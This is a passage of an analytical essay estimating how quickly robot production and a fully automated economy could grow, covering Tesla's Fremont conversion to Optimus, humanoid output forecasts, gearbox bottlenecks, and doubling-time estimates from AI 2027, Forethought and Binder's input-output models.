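The most prominent factory conversion so far is at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California. In January 2026, Vezess' *Befejezi a Model S és a Model X gyártását a Tesla* reported that Musk would replace the Model S and Model X line with one for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Those two models and the Cybertruck had together sold fewer than 51,000 vehicles in 2025, so Tesla was giving up little. The last cars left the line in May, and ClubAlfa's *Tesla ends a 14-year Model S and Model X era at Fremont* reports that the company dismantled the line in 46 days.

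Tesla cleared the hall quickly, but getting a new product to work usually takes longer. Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and Tesla has to create a supply chain, an assembly method and quality checks for it, according to the Polish report *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X*. Tesla planned to begin production in late July or August. Musk warned that output would be extremely slow at first because everything was new, and that the work was not like making cars. A larger plant in Texas is due to start volume production around the summer of 2027.

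Tesla's target for Fremont is a million robots a year, with no stated date. The 51,000 vehicles sold in 2025 include the Cybertruck, which Tesla builds in Texas, so the target amounts to well over 20 robots for every car from the old line. Todd's weight method would predict about nine robots per car. In July, Tesla still had only a pilot line for Optimus and had not published a major update on the robot since the previous December.

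Company targets can far exceed production. Agility's RoboFab plant aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at roughly 150 to 500. Their figure of 16,000 for the whole industry in 2025 is therefore a much safer starting point than any company's announced capacity. If humanoid production is still doubling every six months, the total for 2026 should be about 64,000.

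### How much a sudden demand could add

To see what might happen if robots suddenly became useful, Denain and Rivière looked at products for which demand had risen abruptly. They compared the factor by which annual production grew each year before the rise with the factor afterwards. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
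| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by their range gives 3.2 to 5.1, which shortens the doubling time to between five and about seven months (they give five to eight). For drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, they expect doublings every 10 to 16 months.

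Including rubber would more than double the top of the range, and including the drones would lower the bottom. Rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Demand for a machine that could replace most manual workers might exceed demand in any of these cases, but a peacetime government would have less power to redirect other industries.

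### Factories and gearboxes

The time it takes to build new factories sets a minimum delay before production can speed up. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more, which makes converting old car plants more attractive there than in China.

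Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them might be too low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that density, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is a small share of the industrial workforce in China or the United States.

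Sceptics expect a longer wait. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares robots to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to expand because factories and regulatory approval take time. The speaker also thinks humanoids are nowhere near good enough to replace people. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence improves the robots and the special economic zones remove the need for regulatory approval, so only the factories remain as an obstacle.

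Most components would not limit production. The world makes seven billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, so even millions of humanoids would use a tiny share of them. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, are scarcer. The entire current supply of either would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million.

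The tightest constraint is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement at each joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and suppliers make about three million and two million of these a year, respectively. The supply of either type would therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times 2025 output. The practical limit is lower because other industries also buy reducers, and more dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs.

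Gearbox makers can expand because reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A large demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Designers could also avoid part of the shortage by giving robots simple grippers instead of hands with many joints, since better software sometimes makes up for simpler hardware.

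Their combined forecast starts with a demand shock at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and drones could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting especially hard limits.

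The forecast assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and it mostly leaves out robots helping to build robots. For both reasons, its timeline is slower than it should be for a world with superintelligence.

### From 16,000 humanoids to a million robots a month

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The number of doublings needed is

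log₂(12,000,000 ÷ 16,000) = log₂ 750 ≈ 9.6.

If humanoid production doubled every six months from the middle of 2025, it would reach that rate in about spring 2030, nearly five years later. Denain and Rivière expect the doubling time to lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027. If it were nine months throughout, the same growth would take about seven years. Production would have to double every 4.4 months to reach that rate by the end of 2028, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

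This comparison is inexact because the scenario's million covers many kinds of machine, and humanoids may be a small part of it. On the loosest definition, the world passed a million robots a month some time ago, since drones and wheeled robots together come to about four million. But few of those could work in a factory, and the scenario counts only new designs, many of them far more capable than anything on sale today.

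The result depends heavily on how many of the million robots are humanoids. If all of them are, AI would have to achieve in one year slightly more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible in three, since their demand shock comes at the same time as superintelligence in the race ending. If only a tenth are, the zones would need 1.2 million humanoids a year by the end of 2028. If humanoid production keeps doubling every six months, as it does today, it would reach that rate in about August 2028, although gearbox suppliers would first have to more than double their output.

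## How long a fully automated economy would take to double

Converting car plants and directing workers better can raise robot production quickly for a few years, but both gains run out. After that, a robot economy grows only as fast as its machines can build more machines and the buildings, power stations and mines they need. *AI 2027*, *The industrial explosion* and Binder all estimate a doubling time of about a year. *AI 2027* compares the weight of a car plant with the weight of its cars, *The industrial explosion* compares the cost of factories and robots with what they earn, and Binder analyses government data on 402 American industries.

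### Why workers limit growth today

A workshop with 100 lathes and 100 machinists gains little from another 100 lathes, because nobody is free to run them. Whole countries face the same limit. Companies can order more machines, but the workforce grows slowly whatever they spend, so each additional machine adds less than the last. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment and buildings.

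If robots could do every job in the workshop, its owner could double output by buying 100 lathes and 100 robots. A shortage of workers would no longer limit investment, so owners would have reason to reinvest much more. Suppose equipment worth $100 produces $50 of goods a year, after the cost of materials and repairs. Reinvesting a tenth of those goods makes the economy grow by 5% a year, while reinvesting all of them makes it grow by 50%.

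This kind of growth doesn't depend on inventions. Standard economic theory holds that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, but Binder argues that this assumes workers can't be manufactured. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers what happens if automated workers also do research. Ideas then increase along with labour and capital, and in basic growth models growth keeps accelerating, although Epoch AI accepts that other bottlenecks may matter. The estimates of about a year describe only the initial pace, without this acceleration.

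### A car plant's weight in cars

*AI 2027* starts from a large car plant that weighs less than a million tonnes and makes 750,000 cars a year, each weighing about two tonnes:

750,000 cars × 2 tonnes = 1.5 million tonnes a year

1 million tonnes ÷ 1.5 million tonnes a year ≈ 0.67 years

The plant therefore produces its own weight in cars in eight months or less. Kokotajlo and his colleagues infer that a robot economy run by superintelligences could copy itself in about a year. Replacing the workers with robots hardly changes the calculation. If the plant employed 20,000 people and an 80 kg robot replaced each one, the robots would add 1,600 tonnes, less than 0.2% of the plant's weight.

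Leaving out the suppliers is a more serious problem. Sheet steel, tyres, glass and chips reach a car plant ready-made, and the factories, mines and power stations that produced them have weight too. Suppose the equipment and buildings the suppliers use for this one plant weigh three times as much as the plant. The whole chain then weighs four million tonnes and would take 32 months to produce its own weight in cars. *AI 2027* gives no figure for the suppliers, so the true time could be shorter or longer.

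Cars also differ from much of what a robot economy would need to build. Presses, lathes and the machine tools that make other machine tools take more precise work per tonne than a car, but the concrete floors and steel frames that make up much of a factory's weight take less. Counting tonnes could therefore make the doubling time look too short or too long. Still, ordinary assembly lines already process material fast enough for annual doubling, so any reason to expect a much slower pace has to come from elsewhere in the supply chain.

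### What factories and robots earn

Money is a better measure than weight here, because the price of a machine tool reflects the work that went into it. In the appendix to *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of American factories and their equipment with the value that manufacturers add in a year. Value added means a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, which avoids counting the same steel several times. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion. (The appendix prints "billion" and gives the ratio upside down, but the worked example makes the intention clear.)

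$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time they get from the data. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so robots would have to be paid for as well. They expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots. Most of the reduction from two years comes from their guess that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which leaves them with roughly a year or less.

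However, two years may be too long even with ordinary managers. Dividing capital by output gives the time factories need to produce goods worth as much as themselves, assuming no new equipment starts work until the end. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock grows continuously at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. Allowing for wear would lengthen this estimate. The figures cover only manufacturing, so they leave out the mines, power stations and building firms that would also have to expand, but include makers of food and medicines that would not.

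Davidson and Hadshar also work out how long a humanoid robot would take to earn enough to pay for another one. They imagine that perfect robots appear tomorrow and that AI controls them as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. They estimate that a humanoid currently costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and use $100,000 in their calculation.

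$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Over the full range of costs, the doubling time is between six weeks and seven and a half months. But today's price of a robot includes only a small annual share of the cost of the factory that made it. If companies spread that cost over ten years, they would have to recover it ten times faster in an economy that doubles every year, and five times faster in one that doubles every two years. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, which would nearly cover five times its entire $100,000 price. The factory accounts for only part of that price, so a doubling time of two years looks affordable.

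Building quickly also costs more. Factories now take one or two years to build, but doubling every five months would mean building them in weeks. These two corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that human thinking accounts for half the cost of a robot and that AI would do that thinking almost for free.

They rightly give this estimate less weight than the one based on factories. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce and somebody else supplies the lathe, the building and the electricity. If robots became plentiful and lathes did not, one more robot would add as little as one more lathe does today. The payback time helps predict how eagerly investors would buy the first million robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could double.

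Both of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations give a doubling time of about a year, but they are less certain than this headline figure suggests. In the appendix, they conclude that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and even high-demand products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled only about every two years.

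### Von Neumann's growth rate with two industries

Including every supplier means tracing purchases through the whole economy, which economists do with input-output tables. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. His model, as described in QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, requires only a list of activities and the goods each one uses and makes.

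Imagine an economy with 1,000 identical machines, which robots can use in either machine shops or steel mills. In a machine shop, each machine makes 2.5 new machines a year, and each new machine requires 12 tonnes of steel. In a steel mill, each machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. New machines start work the following year, and nothing wears out.

| Machines in shops | Machines in mills | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Growth |
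|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 16,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 400 | 600 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 600 | 400 | 8,000 | 667 | 67% |

The economy doubles in a year when the shops have 400 machines, which use exactly as much steel as the mills produce. With only 200 machines, steel would pile up unused, and with 600, the shops would run out of it. Von Neumann's growth rate for this economy is therefore 100% a year, and only this mix of industries can achieve it. If people took half the new machines for their own use, growth would fall to 50% a year and the economy would take a little over 20 months to double.

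The same calculation works for hundreds of industries. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces in a year and *A* the input-output table. Let *D* be the goods needed to replace what wears out, and *K* the equipment and buildings that each industry needs, both per unit of its yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*,

where *g* is the growth rate. The three terms on the right are the materials that industries use up, the replacements for worn-out capital and the new capital. A computer finds the one value of *g* at which all the industries that depend on each other can keep growing together.

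### What the tables for 402 industries give

Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the latest available in full detail. He explains the method behind his August 2026 article in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online posts. He wrote the series' appendices with heavy help from AI and calls them less polished than the main text. He keeps the 398 of 402 industries that have matching entries for goods and their makers, and adds public infrastructure such as roads and water systems.

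He then adds two industries, one to supply robots and one to supply computing. Robot makers buy roughly the same inputs as today's makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. In his model, a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the cognitive work of about 130.

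Converted into months, his growth rates give the following doubling times.

| Costs included | Plants keep today's hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Day and night, no stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy as well | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays as well | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption as well | 36 | 26 | 15 |

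Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since machines would still need maintenance but robots could do it faster than human crews. With construction delays included and consumption left out, the economy would double every 9 to 14 months, which is the basis for his figure of roughly a year.

Construction delays matter less than one might expect, because finished factories keep producing while robots build the next ones. With a single industry that would grow at a rate *a* without delays, a delay of *T* years reduces growth to the value of *g* that satisfies

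*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*).

If *a* is 100% a year with continuous compounding, the economy doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay reduces *g* to 57% and lengthens the doubling time to about 15 months. Binder's table uses an average delay of six months for buildings. This corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders install some materials at the start and some just before the end. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the posts give a doubling time of 18 months before the extra cost of mining and energy. This supports the article's claim that the economy would still double in well under two years.

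In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Binder calculates that a robot can pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy still takes a year to double because most of the work goes into making things other than robots.

He also says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly, but his technical figures suggest a substantial effect. For plants that run day and night with normal stoppages, making robot bodies and the computing behind them ten times as expensive cuts growth by about 40% and raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18. At today's operating hours, the doubling time with these higher costs is just over two years, which is still extremely fast by historical standards.

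Assumptions about consumption make an even larger difference. Binder's article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, about twice the doubling time before accounting for mining and construction delays. With those included, the posts give 26 months for a society that saves at a rate economists would consider ordinary in such a boom. Binder thinks the true figure would be lower, because a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, produce twice as much as a rival that started at the same size and reinvested only half. This is plausible in an arms race, though voters who had just lost their jobs might prefer to consume more.

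### Whether the tables can bear the weight

Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds growth rates similar to those for the United States, except in Ireland and Britain, where the data look unreliable. Binder could not find good enough figures for China, but guesses that its growth would be somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

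A greater concern is that the tables describe an economy very different from the one they are being applied to. Leontief forecast steel demand only five years ahead, in an economy of roughly the same shape. Binder has to assume that machinery makers would need the same materials and equipment per unit of output after growing to 16 times their present share of the economy. Some makers' costs would fall with scale, while others might run short of a part that only a few firms can make. Binder considers the assumption of fixed methods conservative overall, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers adapt existing methods to cheap labour.

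Advanced chips are the clearest example of a part that might run short. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling chip production every year could be the main obstacle, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that companies could build more capacity to make up for long lead times. He conceded that he had not investigated the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a broader industry.

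The critic has a point, because an input-output table records how much companies spend on chip-making equipment but not how hard it would be to make ten times as much of it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another reader suggested that chipmakers could expand production of older kinds of chip much more easily, which would help if AI systems can run on them.

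### The first doubling from today's economy

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only once it has the right mix of industries, which today's economies lack. Suppose the economy in the two-industry example starts with only 100 of its 1,000 machines in the shops and 900 in the steel mills, and machines cannot be moved once installed.

In the first year, the shops make 250 new machines, and the planner puts all of them in the shops. In the second, the shops make 875, which the planner divides to reach the right mix. Growth rises from 25% in the first year to 70% in the second and 100% in the third, with no change in technology.

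In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for the United States, using simpler tables that cover 71 industries. He holds people's consumption at its present level and lets a planner choose where to invest. He measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every other industry needs it and it is slow to expand. With plants running day and night and no construction delays, this output doubles in 2.4 years. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two more. If the country reinvests at most 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to start work, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

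Converting existing factories would bring the first doubling forward by only a few months, even if the planner could reuse an unrealistically large share of existing buildings and equipment. Most of the surplus is housing and other buildings of little use to industry, and people still need much of the rest. Converted car plants could therefore produce the first robots early, as *AI 2027* depicts, without making the whole economy grow much sooner.

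The size of the initial investment, like the initial stock of robots, matters less than the doubling time. In a simplified version of the model, investors who put 13% of GDP a year into an automated sector double the economy's output in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% a year, it takes about twelve, because the smaller investment needs about seven more doublings, at roughly one a year, to make up the 130-fold difference.

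On Binder's path, robot numbers grow from almost nothing to 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month within about a year of superintelligence, enough to produce 20 million in 20 months even without further growth. Binder's path is slower, but he assumes no superintelligence and counts only robots that replace workers.

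Binder's timetable starts when full automation becomes possible and assumes that investors act on it at once. Real companies would take time to notice and to learn how to build automated factories. But he also starts with the American economy as it is now, and a country that had already spent years building robots and power stations would have a head start. Binder mentions both effects but does not estimate them.

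### How far the three estimates are independent

Several people worked on more than one of these estimates. *The industrial explosion* credits Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder with the idea of comparing factories with their output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. *AI 2027* has its own calculation but refers readers to Forethought for the wider argument.

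Forethought's factory estimate and Binder's analysis both depend on how much capital American industry uses for each dollar it produces. The factories in Forethought's calculation double in about 17 months if they put new machines to work immediately. Binder's result for free labour at today's hours is 14 months. The similar results suggest that neither calculation contains a large arithmetic error, but they don't show that the shared approach is right. The car-plant calculation uses different data, but it leaves out suppliers and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

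In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer says he also got about a year when he estimated how long a machine shop with human workers would take to duplicate its own equipment. He calls his analysis much cruder than Binder's. It is a small piece of support, but a more independent one, because he started from particular machines instead of national statistics.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, and Binder would probably accept much of it. Binder argues in his posts that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be correct but is a claim about technology.

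### What each estimate assumes about robots

*AI 2027* makes the strongest assumption about AI: its scenario has superintelligences designing the robots and running the factories. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that the machines themselves are no better than today's. Binder assumes only an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and he tries to show that robot dexterity would follow.

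In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledges that the earlier parts took the automation of labour for granted, and argues that a sufficiently capable AI would probably know which machines to build. He also concludes that the hardware is already good enough and has lacked only a competent controller. His main evidence is that people have done skilled work by remote control for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

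Remote control is better evidence that robots can do a task than that they can do it quickly. As Binder says, it was worthwhile only when a person could not be there, partly because working through a machine tends to be slow. In his model, if robots worked at a tenth of the speed he assumes, the economy would need ten times as many of them and ten times as much computing, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase in cost. This would lengthen the doubling time only from 11 months to about 18. But if there were tasks that no robot could do at any speed, the supply of human workers would eventually limit growth again.

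*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers how long such tasks might last. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the movement and perception that come naturally to a small child. In the paper's toy economy, computing power grows by about 20% a year. AI automates thinking after 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92, so human labour remains necessary for about another 80 years.

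The long gap comes from assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computing per hour as thinking and that the supply of computing grows slowly. If the supply doubled every year, the same thresholds would be about 3 and 27 years away. The paper does not establish the ten-million ratio, and Binder's examples of robots folding laundry and assembling boxes suggest that it may be much smaller. But even with yearly doubling, there would be more than 20 years in which AI could design a robot factory but would still need people to build and run it.

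## Whether doubling times could fall to weeks or days

A doubling time of about a year assumes that machines stay as hard to build as they are now. If engineers learned to build robots and factories with half the effort, the same industry could reproduce itself in half the time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* suggests that the doubling time might eventually fall to a few weeks, or even half a day. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in a conversation for Forethought. The evidence for such speeds comes mainly from how costs fall as manufacturers gain experience and how fast living things reproduce.

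### Wright's law and the cost of robots

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general version, the observed tendency of unit costs to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means every unit made so far, not one year's output. As a formula,

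*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*),

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number made so far and *b* measures how fast the maker learns. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the cost halves after 1/*b* doublings. If *b* is one third, each doubling cuts the cost by 21% and three doublings halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar found no robot data they trusted, so in *The industrial explosion* they collected estimates for other sectors. The last column of the table below is calculated from the formula.

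| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK | 1 | 50% |

The chip figure is an outlier partly because it counts doublings of research spending, which has grown far more slowly than the number of transistors made. ARK did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

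If three doublings halve the cost and the first takes a year, the second takes about nine and a half months, the third seven and a half, and the fourth six. Taken literally, this sequence fits infinitely many doublings into less than five years, so something must interrupt it. Davidson and Hadshar end the sequence at the number of robots the Earth could power. They assume that robots use about 100 watts each, as human bodies do, and get 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That would power 100 trillion robots, a billion times more than the roughly 100,000 humanoids they start from. By then, the doubling time would be a few days if costs halve every five doublings, a few hours if they halve every three, and less than a second if they halve with every doubling.

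Nobody could assemble a robot in less than a second, so the learning curve would have to flatten well before that point. The calculation also overstates how much industry as a whole could improve through experience. Humanoids are new, but steelmakers and toolmakers have had a century or more of experience, and each further doubling of their cumulative production takes an enormous amount of output. *The industrial explosion* estimates that world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, which allows only 10 to 13 doublings for industry as a whole, compared with 30 for humanoids. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would then fall from a year to between two and a half and five weeks, or to two or three months if they halved every five. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit how fast robot production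 grows.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in costs comes from experience. Costs fall over the same decades as production grows, but research done elsewhere may cause some of the fall, and lower costs also raise production by attracting more buyers. The Second World War offers a partial test, because governments ordered weapons whatever they cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued anyway. If experience accounts for half the fall, costs halve every six doublings instead of every three, and the doubling time only falls to between two and a half and four months. But AI would presumably also speed up the research behind the other half.

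### Whether superintelligence would learn faster

In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, one reader argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve its costs, because it would learn more from each robot it built. One of the note's authors disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence that learns ten times as much from every robot always has the equivalent of ten times as much experience, so costs would drop once when it takes over from human engineers and then fall at the old rate. If human engineers would reach a doubling time of one month after building 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach it after 10 billion.

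The reader asked whether a robot company run by ten-year-olds would also match Tesla's prices after building ten times as many robots. The author thought the children would get stuck, possibly before making a single working robot, and that human engineers might also get stuck at a level that a superintelligence could pass.

The author's main objection to a permanently steeper curve was that the superintelligence's advantage per robot would have to keep growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold. The reader thought this quite possible, arguing that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works on the first try, while people without modern physics might have needed a thousand failures. The author liked the example and accepted that the advantage could reach 10,000-fold, but thought it might come as one huge jump.

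The size of the advantage matters as much as its form. If costs halve every three doublings, a single tenfold jump in learning cuts them by a little more than half, while a 10,000-fold jump cuts them about 22-fold, enough to shorten a doubling time from a year to 17 days. A steeper curve would cut costs gradually. If they halved every one and a half doublings, ten doublings would cut them about a hundredfold rather than tenfold.

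There is no evidence yet about how a superintelligence would learn from production. The estimated doubling time of about a year already includes some of the gain from superintelligence, because Davidson and Hadshar assumed that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as fast. Some lessons also take a fixed time to learn, such as how long a new bearing takes to wear out.

### Flies, rats and algae

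The AI Futures Project points out that plants and insects often double in weeks and bacteria in hours. Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to build complicated machines, so they look at animals with brains. In warm conditions, two fruit flies can multiply to about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, which are stronger and smarter, can double in about six weeks.

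*The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, treated these figures as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. A reader thought they should be a lower bound, since evolution does not find the best possible design, just as a cheetah's speed is not the limit for a machine. The author who replied agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but did not accept "lower bound" either. The author argued that engineers might do better or worse than evolution, because a fruit fly may not be capable of rebuilding an economy, however fast it breeds. This seems right, since flies show that something with a brain can double in days, but no animal makes the machines that make all other machines.

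How fast something reproduces also depends heavily on its surroundings. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), the fastest bacteria can copy themselves in about 500 seconds, while bacteria in extreme environments take roughly a thousand years. A robot economy that ran short of energy or materials would slow down too, even if its machines were well designed.

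The fastest example in *AI 2027* is a new kind of algae that ordinary sea creatures cannot digest. It doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Specially designed predators turn it into more useful products and feed these to floating factories, which build rockets and more floating factories.

Two months at two doublings a day is about 120 doublings, which would turn one cell into

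2^120 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 cells.

If each algal cell is a hundredth of a millimetre across, about 3.6 × 10^24 cells would cover the sea in a single layer. One cell could produce that many in 82 doublings, or 41 days. After 120 doublings, or 60 days, the algae would weigh about a fifth as much as the Earth.

Real algae can double even faster than this in good conditions, but they don't cover the sea. The ocean's drifting algae produce roughly their own weight in new growth every week, yet their total mass changes little from year to year because small animals and viruses destroy them almost as fast as they grow. Shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron also limit them. Since the 1990s, researchers have released iron into iron-poor waters and produced large blooms, which faded within weeks. Light also limits growth, because once the algae are thick enough to absorb most of the sunlight, extra cells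 only shade one another and the total can grow by no more than a fixed amount each day.

Being indigestible would protect the algae in *AI 2027* from grazing animals, at least until something evolved to eat them, but not from shortages. Covering the sea would also produce less material than one might expect. A film one cell thick weighs about ten grams per square metre, or 3.6 billion tonnes over the whole ocean. That is roughly twice the world's annual steel output by weight, and most of it would be water.

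Another reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that such an organism would be hard to control. To be useful, it must spend energy making whatever the AI wants, so mutants that stop would have more energy for reproduction and would soon outnumber the rest. Even if the designers prevented the organism from evolving, parasites could evolve to exploit it.

### Cells and supply chains

An alga takes in everything it needs from the surrounding water, mostly a few common elements, and each cell contains all the machinery for making another. A robot factory needs steel, copper, plastics, magnets and extremely pure silicon, which come from different factories that buy their own equipment from others. The AI Futures Project sees this specialisation as an advantage for machines, since factories can exchange parts while an organism has to do everything itself. Specialisation makes each step more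 productive but adds time between steps.

These delays slow growth far more when an industry is growing fast. Suppose an industry would double every year if materials moved instantly, but they take ten weeks to pass through the supply chain. Its doubling time rises from 52 weeks to about 59. If the industry would otherwise double every week, the same delay would raise its doubling time to about four and a half weeks. An industry that doubled in days would need most of its suppliers close together and almost no stock in warehouses.

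Energy could also keep factories from doubling as fast as living things. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that because present panels take one to four years, a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. (The limit is slightly looser, because new panels can help power the production of the next ones. With a one-year payback, the panels could double in about eight months.) Someone else replied that duckweed, a floating plant, also runs on sunlight and doubles far faster, so physics does not require such a slow payback.

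Binder tested this in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Manufacturers build today's solar panels to last about 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles within months, panels need to last only about a year, so they can be much thinner and lighter. Binder's design would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, including its batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. It relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers do not yet make at scale.

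Building the factories that make the panels also takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy most of these factories are too new to have made many panels, so the construction energy per panel is higher. Binder includes this energy, along with construction times and delays of up to 12 days at every step in the supply chain, and calculates that energy constraints would allow a doubling time of between ten days and a month.

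That is good evidence that energy need not rule out doubling in weeks, but energy is only part of the economy. Binder estimates that with present methods and factories running at full capacity, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He expects better technology to speed up mining and smelting as well. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains and whose limits he could not work out from basic physics.

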